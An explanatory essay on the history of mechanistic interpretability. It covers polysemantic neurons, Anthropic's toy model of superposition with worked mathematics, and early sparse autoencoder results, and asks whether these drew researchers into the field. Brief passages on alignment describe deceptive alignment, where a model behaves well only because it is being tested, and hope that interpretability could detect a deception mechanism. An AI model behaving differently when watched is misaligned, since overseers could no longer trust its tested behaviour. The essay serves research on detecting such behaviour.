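# How superposition and sparse autoencoder results drew researchers into interpretability

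## Interpretability before September 2022, and how to tell whether a result drew people in

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers write the training procedure but not the weights, and a list of the weights does not by itself explain how the network works. Until 2022, only a small group studied this problem under the name "mechanistic interpretability", and they published mostly on websites and forums. In September 2022, the AI company Anthropic published a small model of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.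 Sparse autoencoders, a method for separating these features, followed in 2023 and 2024, and the field grew fast. Whether these results caused the growth depends partly on what the field already had before them.

### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons, simple units that each compute one number, called an activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. A layer of 500 neurons turns every input into 500 activations, which we can picture as a point in a 500-dimensional activation space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is any weighted combination of neurons. For example, if neuron 3 has activation 1 and neuron 7 has activation 2, the direction "0.6 of neuron 3 plus 0.8 of neuron 7" has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Nothing in the mathematics makes the axes more meaningful than other directions.

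A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or a floppy ear. Researchers usually treat it as a direction in activation space. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron, and researchers only need to label that neuron.

Researchers can investigate what a neuron responds to by searching a dataset for the images that activate it most, or by optimising an image, which means starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step until the neuron's activation is high. *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in the online journal *Distill*, applied both methods to GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. Dataset images don't separate what causes the activation from what tends to appear alongside it, and optimisation tends to yield one extreme example. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimised several images at once and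 added a term that favoured differences between them. One neuron that had looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and a spoon of the right colour and texture also activated it.

The same technique produced the field's best-known awkward case, unit 55 of the layer labelled mixed4e, whose optimised images showed cats, foxes and cars. The article took such mixtures as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to this neuron and reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a common factor but found none, because the optimised images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each quite distinct. They called such neurons polysemantic.

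Polysemantic neurons are a practical problem because explanations in this field rely on the connections between neurons. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine one at a time. The obvious alternative was to study other directions instead of neurons, but in 2017 no one knew which directions to pick. *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons did, and admitted to having "almost no clue" how to select meaningful ones.

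Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one proposed explanation for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that observing polysemanticity does not alone establish that superposition explains it.

### Why alignment researchers wanted to look inside

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Testers usually check a system by watching what it does, but this covers only the situations they thought of. It also can't distinguish a model that behaves well because it is being tested from one that behaves well in general, since both give the same answers during the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure deceptive alignment and says that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust against it.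 If researchers could read the model's computation, they might be able to tell the two kinds of model apart.

Anthropic's researchers gave a broader version of the argument before any of the superposition results. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that developers and users keep discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model is trained. They hoped that reverse engineering would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps let researchers anticipate problems in models not yet built. Five years later, Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current methods suffice for the failures that matter most.

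*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field by two researchers from its academic side, reports that many members of the mechanistic interpretability community came from outside language research or from outside machine learning altogether. Arguments that language models posed an existential risk, and that deeper understanding could reduce it, often drew them in, and these arguments did not depend on superposition.

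### The field in mid-2022

The Circuits work began at OpenAI, where Chris Olah started explaining neurons by their weights in 2018. *Zoom In* opened a series of articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. It made three claims, which it labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into understandable "circuits", and that similar features and circuits recur across networks.

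The main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The weights form a five-by-five grid in which the positive ones lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron adds up evidence for the curve along its length. The team then set weights by hand according to this explanation and got a detector that behaved much like the original. They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for the claim about recurrence across networks. They also described interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field had no agreement on what to study or how to judge a result, and invited readers to join the project in an open Slack channel.

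Alignment researchers noticed the essay at once. In a forum post that reused its title, *Zoom In*, Evan Hubinger praised its claims as concrete, testable and something a field might be built on. The term "mechanistic interpretability" also dates from this period. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined it to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most for a classifier's decision and which were then losing credibility.

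Several of the people involved moved to Anthropic and turned from images to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. MLP layers, which contain neurons of the kind described above, sit between the attention layers. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. GPT-3, a prominent large language model at the time, had 96 layers and used both attention and MLPs.

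In the two-layer models they found a mechanism they named the induction head, which depends on two attention heads working in sequence. The first copies information about the previous token into each position. The second uses that information to find where the current token occurred earlier, and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair makes "sat" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked whether such heads account for in-context learning, a model's growing accuracy as it reads further into a text. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short stretch of training in which most of the in-context learning appeared. When the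 team altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the in-context learning shifted to that point too. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models.

This work also had an audience. An Alignment Forum post, *Transformer Circuits*, announced the first paper, and the person who wrote the post had watched all the accompanying videos. Elhage and colleagues conceded that they had had "much less success" with MLP layers, which contain the neurons, and called this a major weakness. By mid-2022, the community had a method that worked on attention heads in small models, but neurons remained an acknowledged obstacle.

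The third body of work was older and larger, and much of it developed without contact with the other two. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had published analyses of language models' internals since about 2016. They trained probes, simple classifiers that test whether a layer's activations contain information such as the grammatical role of a word. They also studied attention patterns and single neurons, and argued at length about what such evidence was worth, since a careless probe could seem to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body in NLP, gave interpretability its own track at its conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' goals and methods for studying language models directly continued this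 research, a claim that later contributed to friction between the communities. NLP researchers also knew about polysemantic neurons, and Saphra and Wiegreffe's history cites work on them from 2020 and 2021 alongside *Zoom In*.

It is hard to establish how many people this work involved. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic community shared most of its research on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, until mid-2023. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only isolated works between 2010 and 2022, a result that leaves out nearly everything described above.

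### Catalysts and four tests for them

Here, a catalyst is a result without which fewer people would have entered the field, or they would have entered later or worked on something else. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the result. The definition also covers effects of very different sizes. A result might enlarge the field by persuading a physicist to leave physics, or it might only change the first project of a student who was already going into interpretability.

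Researchers often use the word more loosely. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) credits Anthropic's 2022 study with having "catalyzed" research on sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the reissue of a 2024 Anthropic report, likewise describes superposition research as triggering efforts to apply dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Both statements are about how one idea led to another, and they could be true even if everyone who took up the new method had already been in the field for years.

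Four kinds of evidence bear on the stricter sense: timing, content, testimony and comparison.

The timing test is whether entry into the field rose after the result rather than before it. It is better for ruling out an effect than for confirming one. If the number of newcomers was already climbing steeply in 2021, a paper published in September 2022 did not start the climb, though it may have steepened it. A rise soon after the paper is only weak evidence that the paper caused it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the superposition study, and interest in everything to do with language models rose with it. The superposition study and the sparse autoencoder papers also need to be dated separately, since a surge in 2024 fits the later work far better.

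The number of papers can also rise without anyone new entering the field. If fifty people posted their findings on forums in 2021 and the same fifty sent them to conferences in 2024, a count of conference papers would go from zero to fifty. Relabelling has the same effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe established NLP researchers taking up the term "mechanistic" for work much like what they already did. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that a keyword search misses relevant papers that do not use the term and picks up papers from biology or physics that do. Counts of new authors or programme participants, where they exist, are better than counts of papers.

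A second check is whether the newcomers worked on superposition or sparse autoencoders. If most of them chose other subjects, the results are unlikely to have attracted them by offering a research problem, although a famous paper may still attract people to a field where they then work on something else. If most did work on these subjects, the topic may have drawn them, or they may have arrived for other reasons and picked the project with the clearest instructions. A list of follow-up papers doesn't identify newcomers either. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a "flurry" of works after Anthropic's first sparse autoencoder results, but one of these comes from Anthropic itself, and another has a lead author who had already published on circuits.

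Testimony is the only direct evidence of motive, the half of the definition that can't be observed. When someone writes that a particular paper made them change careers, we learn why at least one person did so. But testimony is also the easiest evidence to read too much into. People reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and those who stayed and did well leave more accounts than those who left. A citation in a paper's introduction shows that the paper builds on earlier work, but that work need not be the reason its author entered the field. A newcomer may also sincerely name several causes. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention grants from charities, a training programme for people from outside machine learning, and student societies that discuss existential risk. Any of these could have been decisive for someone who also admired the superposition study.

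Comparing interpretability with neighbouring areas that had no such result is the closest we can come to testing whether the field as a whole would have grown as much without it. If those areas grew just as fast, the result was probably not needed to explain the growth. This comparison is necessary because the language-model boom could also have drawn people in. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of publication trends, attributes the rise of mechanistic interpretability to that boom, on the grounds that the pressure to understand models grows as they become larger and more consequential. That plausibly explains the demand, but it doesn't explain why people met it with this kind of research rather than another way of checking models, a choice that a particular result could have influenced.

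The main difficulty in comparing interpretability with neighbouring fields is choosing the fields. NLP interpretability is the closest in subject, but it stops being an unaffected control once its researchers start calling their work "mechanistic". Other branches of alignment share some funders and students with interpretability, so a person who chooses interpretability over one of them counts as a gain for one field and a loss for the other. This makes the gap between the two fields larger than the effect on total numbers.

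Together, the tests can distinguish cases that look the same on a growth curve. If the number of newcomers rises when expected and they work on the result, but similar areas grow equally fast, the result probably steered people who were coming anyway. If interpretability grows faster than similar areas but few newcomers work on superposition or sparse autoencoders, the more likely causes are money, training or the field's overall reputation. The evidence that a result drew people in would be strongest if interpretability began to outpace comparable areas after the result appeared, and if the growth came from people who worked on the result and say they would otherwise have done something else.

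## The toy model of superposition

By 2022, researchers had a hypothesis about polysemantic neurons but no network in which they could check it. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers can't be certain whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars mixes two features or tracks one they haven't recognised. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by inventing the features themselves. The team, mostly at Anthropic, generated artificial data, trained very small networks to compress it into fewer dimensions, and inspected the weights to see how the networks represented each feature.

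Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition to earlier work by Arora and others on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Arora's group suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings might be a sum of one vector for each meaning. Elhage and colleagues claimed to be the first to show unambiguously that a trained network stores features this way.

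### The data and the network

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature's number is 0 with probability S, and otherwise it is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity, and 1 − S is the density, the probability that the feature is active. The team chose sparse data because many real features seem rare. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, for example, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. They also assumed that there are more useful features than neurons, and that some features matter more than others. A detector for floppy ears is very useful to a classifier that tells dog breeds apart. Each feature i therefore has an importance, Iᵢ.

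The network has two steps. The first compresses the n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

W is a table of weights with one column per feature. The column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The second step tries to rebuild the input:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so its output for feature i measures how far h points along Wᵢ. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a reader's explainer, explains why the model uses the same weights twice. If the columns of W all had length one and were at right angles to each other, Wᵀ would undo W exactly, so it should be close to the best choice when they are nearly at right angles. Reusing the weights also puts the whole result in one table, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries show how strongly the network stores each feature, and the other entries show how much each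 pair of features interferes.

The bias b is a fixed number added to each output. It allows the network to output the average value of a feature that it doesn't store, and a negative bias cancels small amounts of noise. ReLU then replaces any negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

### Two features in one dimension

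The smallest interesting case has two features and a single dimension, so h is one number. Suppose both features have importance 1 and each is independently active with probability p. The network could represent only the first feature, or it could represent both in opposite directions along the same dimension.

Packing uses the weights W = [1, −1] with no bias, so h = x₁ − x₂ and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, with value 0.6, then h is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is active, with the same value, then h is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6, which is also correct. Packing fails only when both are active. With values 0.6 and 0.4, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages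 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

Keeping only the first feature means W = [1, 0]. The network then rebuilds x₁ perfectly, and its best output for x₂ is the average, p/2. The expected squared error is the variance of x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4.

Packing gives a lower loss than keeping one feature when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, or when p is below 4/7 (about 0.57). At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.0008 for packing and 0.0160 for keeping one feature, nearly twenty times as much. At p = 0.8, packing has the higher loss, 0.213 against 0.107. Packing adds to the loss only when both features are active at once, which almost never happens when features are rare.

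The ReLU is essential here. Without it, inputs of 0.6 and 0 would produce outputs of 0.6 and −0.6, when the second output should be 0. The same packing would then have a loss of 2p/3, which at every value of p is more than twice the loss from keeping only one feature.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying the density from 1 to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times the first. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They also calculated the losses of the three obvious solutions, which were to keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or pack both. The trained networks fell into regions that roughly matched these calculations. The researchers called the boundary between regions a phase change because the loss curves of two solutions cross there and the best weights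 jump from one arrangement to the other.

Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, then solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues printed with the paper, he reported a regime they had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both about 1/√2, so the network stores the two features in the same direction and each output is close to their average. In the example above, the loss is then p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network keeps one feature and guesses the mean of the other. McGrath also found that some of the boundaries are gradual, which explained a blurry patch in the original diagram.

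### From two features to hundreds

The paper's first experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always stored the five most important features and ignored the rest, and so did the ReLU version when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, the ReLU network began to store more than five. The less important ones went into superposition first, in pairs with exactly opposite directions, as in the worked example. When features were very rare, every feature was in superposition. An experiment with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

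The mathematics behind this is a balance of two terms. For the version without the ReLU, the team adapted an earlier result on linear networks and obtained a loss that behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second grows whenever two directions are not at right angles, and in a linear network this penalty always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. For the network with a ReLU, the team split the loss by how many features are active at once. When features are very sparse, nearly all inputs that aren't blank contain exactly one. In those inputs, interference that pushes another output below zero adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU removes it. Interference that pushes an output above zero does add to the loss, but a negative bias can cancel small amounts of it.

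To see how many features the network could hold, Elhage and colleagues took 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and raised the sparsity step by step. They expected the number of dimensions per feature to fall smoothly. Instead it stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range, because the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs. They then defined a dimensionality for each feature:

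Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores feature i, and the denominator counts how many features share its direction, including itself. When two features of length 1 point in opposite directions, each adds 1 to the other's denominator, so D is 1/2. For three directions spaced evenly around a circle, each neighbour adds 1/4, so D is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The features in the trained networks clustered at a few such fractions, each corresponding to a particular shape.

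| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes are solutions of the Thomson problem, which is about how electric charges spread out when they repel one another on a sphere. Under simplifying assumptions, the toy network's loss becomes a generalised version of that problem. A network with 30 dimensions can use many small shapes at once, each in its own set of dimensions at right angles to the others, so features in different shapes never interfere.

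The team had also noticed, without explaining it, that the dimensionalities tended to add up to the total number of dimensions. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, later gave a reason in a comment on the web version. When the directions are well spread out, a feature's dimensionality is nearly the same as its leverage score, a quantity from numerical linear algebra whose total always equals the number of independent dimensions.

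Real features aren't all equally common or independent, and removing these assumptions distorts the shapes. The team trained networks with five features in two dimensions, which normally form a pentagon, and made one feature progressively rarer. As it became rarer, the other four spread into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Features that always appeared together tended to take directions at right angles, while features that never appeared together tended to take opposite ones. If there was too little room, the network could represent two features that always appeared together as a single direction for their sum.

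Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true", and thought there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to their model. They were a little more hopeful about a link with adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. Interference lets an attacker disturb one feature by slightly changing many others. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The team still hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

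### Computing with features in superposition

A network that only stores features and recovers them isn't doing much. To find out whether one could also compute with features in superposition, the team trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. Features could now be negative, with values from −1 to 1. The hidden layer had its own ReLU, which made it a layer of neurons in the ordinary sense, and the network had separate weights for its two steps:

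h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Absolute value suits the test because two neurons can compute it exactly, one responding to positive values and the other to negative ones: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the trained model used this solution.

The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute absolute values exactly for 20 features. With dense features, each neuron served a single feature. As sparsity increased, a few neurons began to serve several unimportant features, and at a density of 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic, though the network still computed useful approximations. At intermediate sparsity, the same layer contained some neurons with one clear meaning and others with many, as researchers had seen in image classifiers.

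The team analyzed one of these networks and found a trick they called asymmetric superposition. A neuron might receive one feature with weight 2 and a second with weight −1/2, then pass its activation to the first output with weight 1/2 and to the second with weight 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength, but the first feature interferes heavily with the second output while the second barely affects the first output. Another neuron then suppresses the second output whenever the first feature would push it too high, and the final ReLU removes the remaining interference.

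Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from these results that a trained network is a noisy, compressed imitation of a much larger one, in which every feature would have its own neuron. If so, an interpretability researcher's job is to recover the larger network. This gave the field a more definite goal than looking for meaningful directions.

### How far the result reaches

The experiments show that superposition happens in at least some trained networks, but they can't show whether it happens in GPT-3 or InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They had built sparsity into the data and forced the features through a bottleneck, and they could only argue that these conditions were realistic.

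Their best evidence that the results extended beyond toy networks was that the toy networks reproduced patterns already seen in real ones. In InceptionV1, later layers contain more polysemantic neurons than earlier ones. Later layers also detect more specific things, such as floppy ears instead of edges, and these are rarer, so the toy model predicts more superposition there. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because other mechanisms can also produce polysemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the simplest, in which a network stores two features in perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the neurons, so both neurons respond to both features without any superposition. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* adds that the table WᵀW describes a single bottleneck with the same weights on both sides, whereas a deep model has many layers. In late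 2026, Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, claimed that standard measurements had partly mischaracterized neurons that respond to a shared word form.

The toy model also assumes that features are directions, and a later experiment tested this assumption more fairly. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that a simple linear probe couldn't read the state of the board from its activations, although a more complex probe could. This counted against the assumption. Chris Olah suggested that the model might be using a different set of features. Neel Nanda, who had co-written the 2021 paper on transformer circuits, then found them, as he described in a comment on the web version. The network recorded each square as "mine" or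 "theirs" instead of black or white, and a linear probe could read the board in those terms. Because the prediction could have failed, its success is good evidence for linear features in that model. It has no direct bearing on superposition, since features can be directions without outnumbering the model's dimensions.

### Three ways to deal with superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* argued that superposition makes some safety claims hard to support, because researchers can't list all of a model's features by going through its neurons when those features overlap. With a complete list, they could begin to argue that the model contains no mechanism for, say, deliberately deceiving its users. Elhage and colleagues expected capable models to have a concept of deception, because a model of the world needs one. They hoped for subtler claims, such as that no feature related to deception takes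 part in certain circuits. They proposed three ways to address the problem of superposition.

The first was to build models without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on the total activation of the hidden layer is enough to remove it, but this raises the loss. In a language model the increase could be large. Language models store facts about people whose names make up less than one in a million tokens, and the rarer a feature is, the more a network benefits from representing it in superposition. The team thought mixture-of-experts models might reduce the increase in loss, because they switch on only a fraction of their neurons for each token and so can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

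The second approach was to search a trained model's activations for an overcomplete basis, a set with more feature directions than the activations have dimensions. Sparse autoencoders later became the best-known method for doing this. The search leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't hurt the model's performance, but the team expected it to be a huge engineering problem. For a large language model, it would start from a table of perhaps millions of neurons by billions of tokens, with an unknown number of features to find.

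The third approach combined the other two by changing the model just enough to make the search easier. Elhage and colleagues believed all three would work for toy networks but looked very difficult for large ones. An open problem with several plausible approaches is useful to a newcomer who has the resources to work on it.

### What outsiders could take up

The toy model was unusually easy to start experimenting with. The network in the first experiment has 100 weights and 20 biases, so an ordinary laptop can train it. *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive web page, lets visitors choose the paper's settings and train the network on the page. A few of the results are harder to reproduce. For one set of pictures, the team trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the best, and they warned that networks with two hidden dimensions are surprisingly hard to optimise. They published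 one notebook of code for some of the main figures and another for the theoretical phase diagrams. The first was incomplete because their experiments depended on Anthropic's internal code.

The September 2022 version also included comments from three outside groups that had repeated parts of the work. Kshitij Sachan, an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that Redwood had reproduced all the plots in two sections. McGrath had reproduced the same sections before adding his exact solution. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI had reproduced several plots "with very little fuss". All of them wrote their own code from an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code is unlikely to explain the findings.

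These comments are weaker evidence that the paper drew anyone in. Elhage and colleagues had invited them from people who had already discussed the results with them and who worked at organisations already studying such questions. The web version now carries ten comments, and the later ones come from a wider circle, including Zhang and another doctoral student, Marius Hobbhahn, who repeated the basic experiments and all of one later section and found the same results. Adam Jermyn, a former research fellow in computational astrophysics, seems to have changed fields, but he had started on the subject before the paper appeared, since its September 2022 acknowledgements thank him for insights into the mathematics. He later worked with Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer to train toy networks in which every neuron had one meaning, and reported that in some limits this might not reduce performance.

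Other readers published their own material on the paper. Nanda and Jess Smith recorded a video, *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition*. In spring 2024 one reader set out to reproduce every plot in the paper and published the notebook as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2024). Another, who reported being relatively new to mechanistic interpretability, had struggled to picture interference and wrote an explainer that works through it by hand, also called *Toy Models of Superposition*. These examples show people learning from the paper, but not how many others did the same or what brought them to it.

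The paper ended with 14 open questions, several of which required no experience with language models. They included whether there is a statistical test for superposition, whether superposition disappears in large enough models, and whether a version of the toy model can be solved exactly. The team considered how to control whether superposition occurs the most important question in practice. Redwood's follow-up, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), made progress on the exact solution within weeks. It replaced the ReLU with a quadratic function and treated the hidden dimensions as a limited capacity to divide among features. In the optimal division, features share capacity only when a little more of it would reduce the loss equally for each of them.

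Elhage and colleagues also connected their problem to existing mathematics from other fields. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements, which is possible if most of the numbers are zero. Its theorems show that recovering n numbers, of which at most k are non-zero, takes a number of measurements m that grows at least as fast as k log(n/k). In the toy model, k is roughly the density times n, so the bound limits how many features fit into m dimensions. This limit grows in proportion to m, not exponentially, but it rises quickly with sparsity. If features are active 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the limit is nearly seven times higher. Sparse coding, also known as dictionary learning, covers the harder case in which the directions are unknown too, as they are for anyone studying a real model. Researchers trained in either subject could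 recognise the problem, and academics later developed the theory further in works such as *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

### Interference between weights

Three years later, Anthropic's *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reinterpreted the same small network as a very simple circuit whose task is to copy each feature to its own output. The table WᵀW then contains the effective connections between features. Some of these connections do the copying, while others, called interference weights, exist only because the features overlap. Finding the right features therefore isn't enough to explain a model, because a researcher who traces the connections between them will find many that serve no purpose.

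One way to identify an interference weight is to remove it and measure whether the loss gets worse. In a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, this test separated useful weights from interference. When the team trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were strongly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between them. But in a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would also discard some that matter. Removing weights one at a time is impractical in a large model, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, and Anthropic was already extracting tens of millions of features.

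The team therefore tried estimates that were easier to compute, such as the average size of a connection's effect, and found some of them promising in the toy network. They suggested that interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than just its behaviour on one example. They also asked readers to treat the note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said that much more could be done with toy models.

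## Sparse autoencoders and the research they prompted

Elhage and colleagues had proposed searching trained models for overlapping feature directions. Within three months, a team at another company reported that a simple network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could recover such directions from artificial data. By June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs on commercial language models, and many other researchers were trying to improve the method.

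### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one activation vector x from the model under study, such as the 512 numbers that a layer produces for one token. It turns x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every number is zero, and is trained to rebuild x from f. Each entry of f is the activation of a unit called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent matches one of the model's features, but this isn't guaranteed.

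The encoder computes the latents, and the decoder rebuilds the activation:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are biases. Column i of D is the direction dᵢ that belongs to latent i, so x̂ is c plus the sum of fᵢdᵢ over all latents. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise, on average over millions or billions of activations,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

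The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active latent. The directions in D usually have length one. Otherwise the SAE could halve every fᵢ and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

When several codes reconstruct an activation equally well, the penalty favours the one whose latents have the smallest sum. For example, the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) have length one, lie 120° apart in a plane and add up to zero. The codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) therefore both reconstruct the activation d₁ with zero error, since the second only adds one copy of each direction. Their latents sum to 1 and 4, so training favours the first. Any code of the form (1 + t, t, t) with t ≥ 0 also reconstructs d₁, and its sum, 1 + 3t, is lowest when t is zero and only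 one latent is active.

A single-step encoder can't always find the best code. If it uses the same three directions as its weights and has no bias, the activation d₁ produces 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the correct code. But d₁ + d₂ gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) after the ReLU, half the correct strengths, and no other encoder weights would get every such pair right. Older dictionary learning methods avoid this problem by searching for the best code separately for each input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred the simple encoder because it can handle very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself can't access.

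Researchers choose λ by hand, and their choice affects the results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of informal notes, gives results for SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on a one-layer and a four-layer transformer. "Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. A score of 100% means the model predicts as well as it did with the original activation, and 0% means it predicts as badly as if the activation had been set to zero.

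| λ | Active latents (one-layer model) | Loss recovered | Active latents (four-layer model) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 98.3% | 81.6 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 96.4% | 33.2 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 91.4% | 8.7 | 83.9% |

A code with 20 active latents is easier to read than one with 100, but it leaves out more of what the model uses.

### The first reports

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted an interim report called *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They said Anthropic's superposition results had motivated the project. Their first experiment also used invented features, which were 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They matched each true direction to its closest latent and averaged how well the pairs lined up. The SAE recovered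 nearly all the directions across an almost tenfold range of λ, even with several times as many latents as true features. This slightly surprised the team, since an SAE might have reached a low error with the wrong directions.

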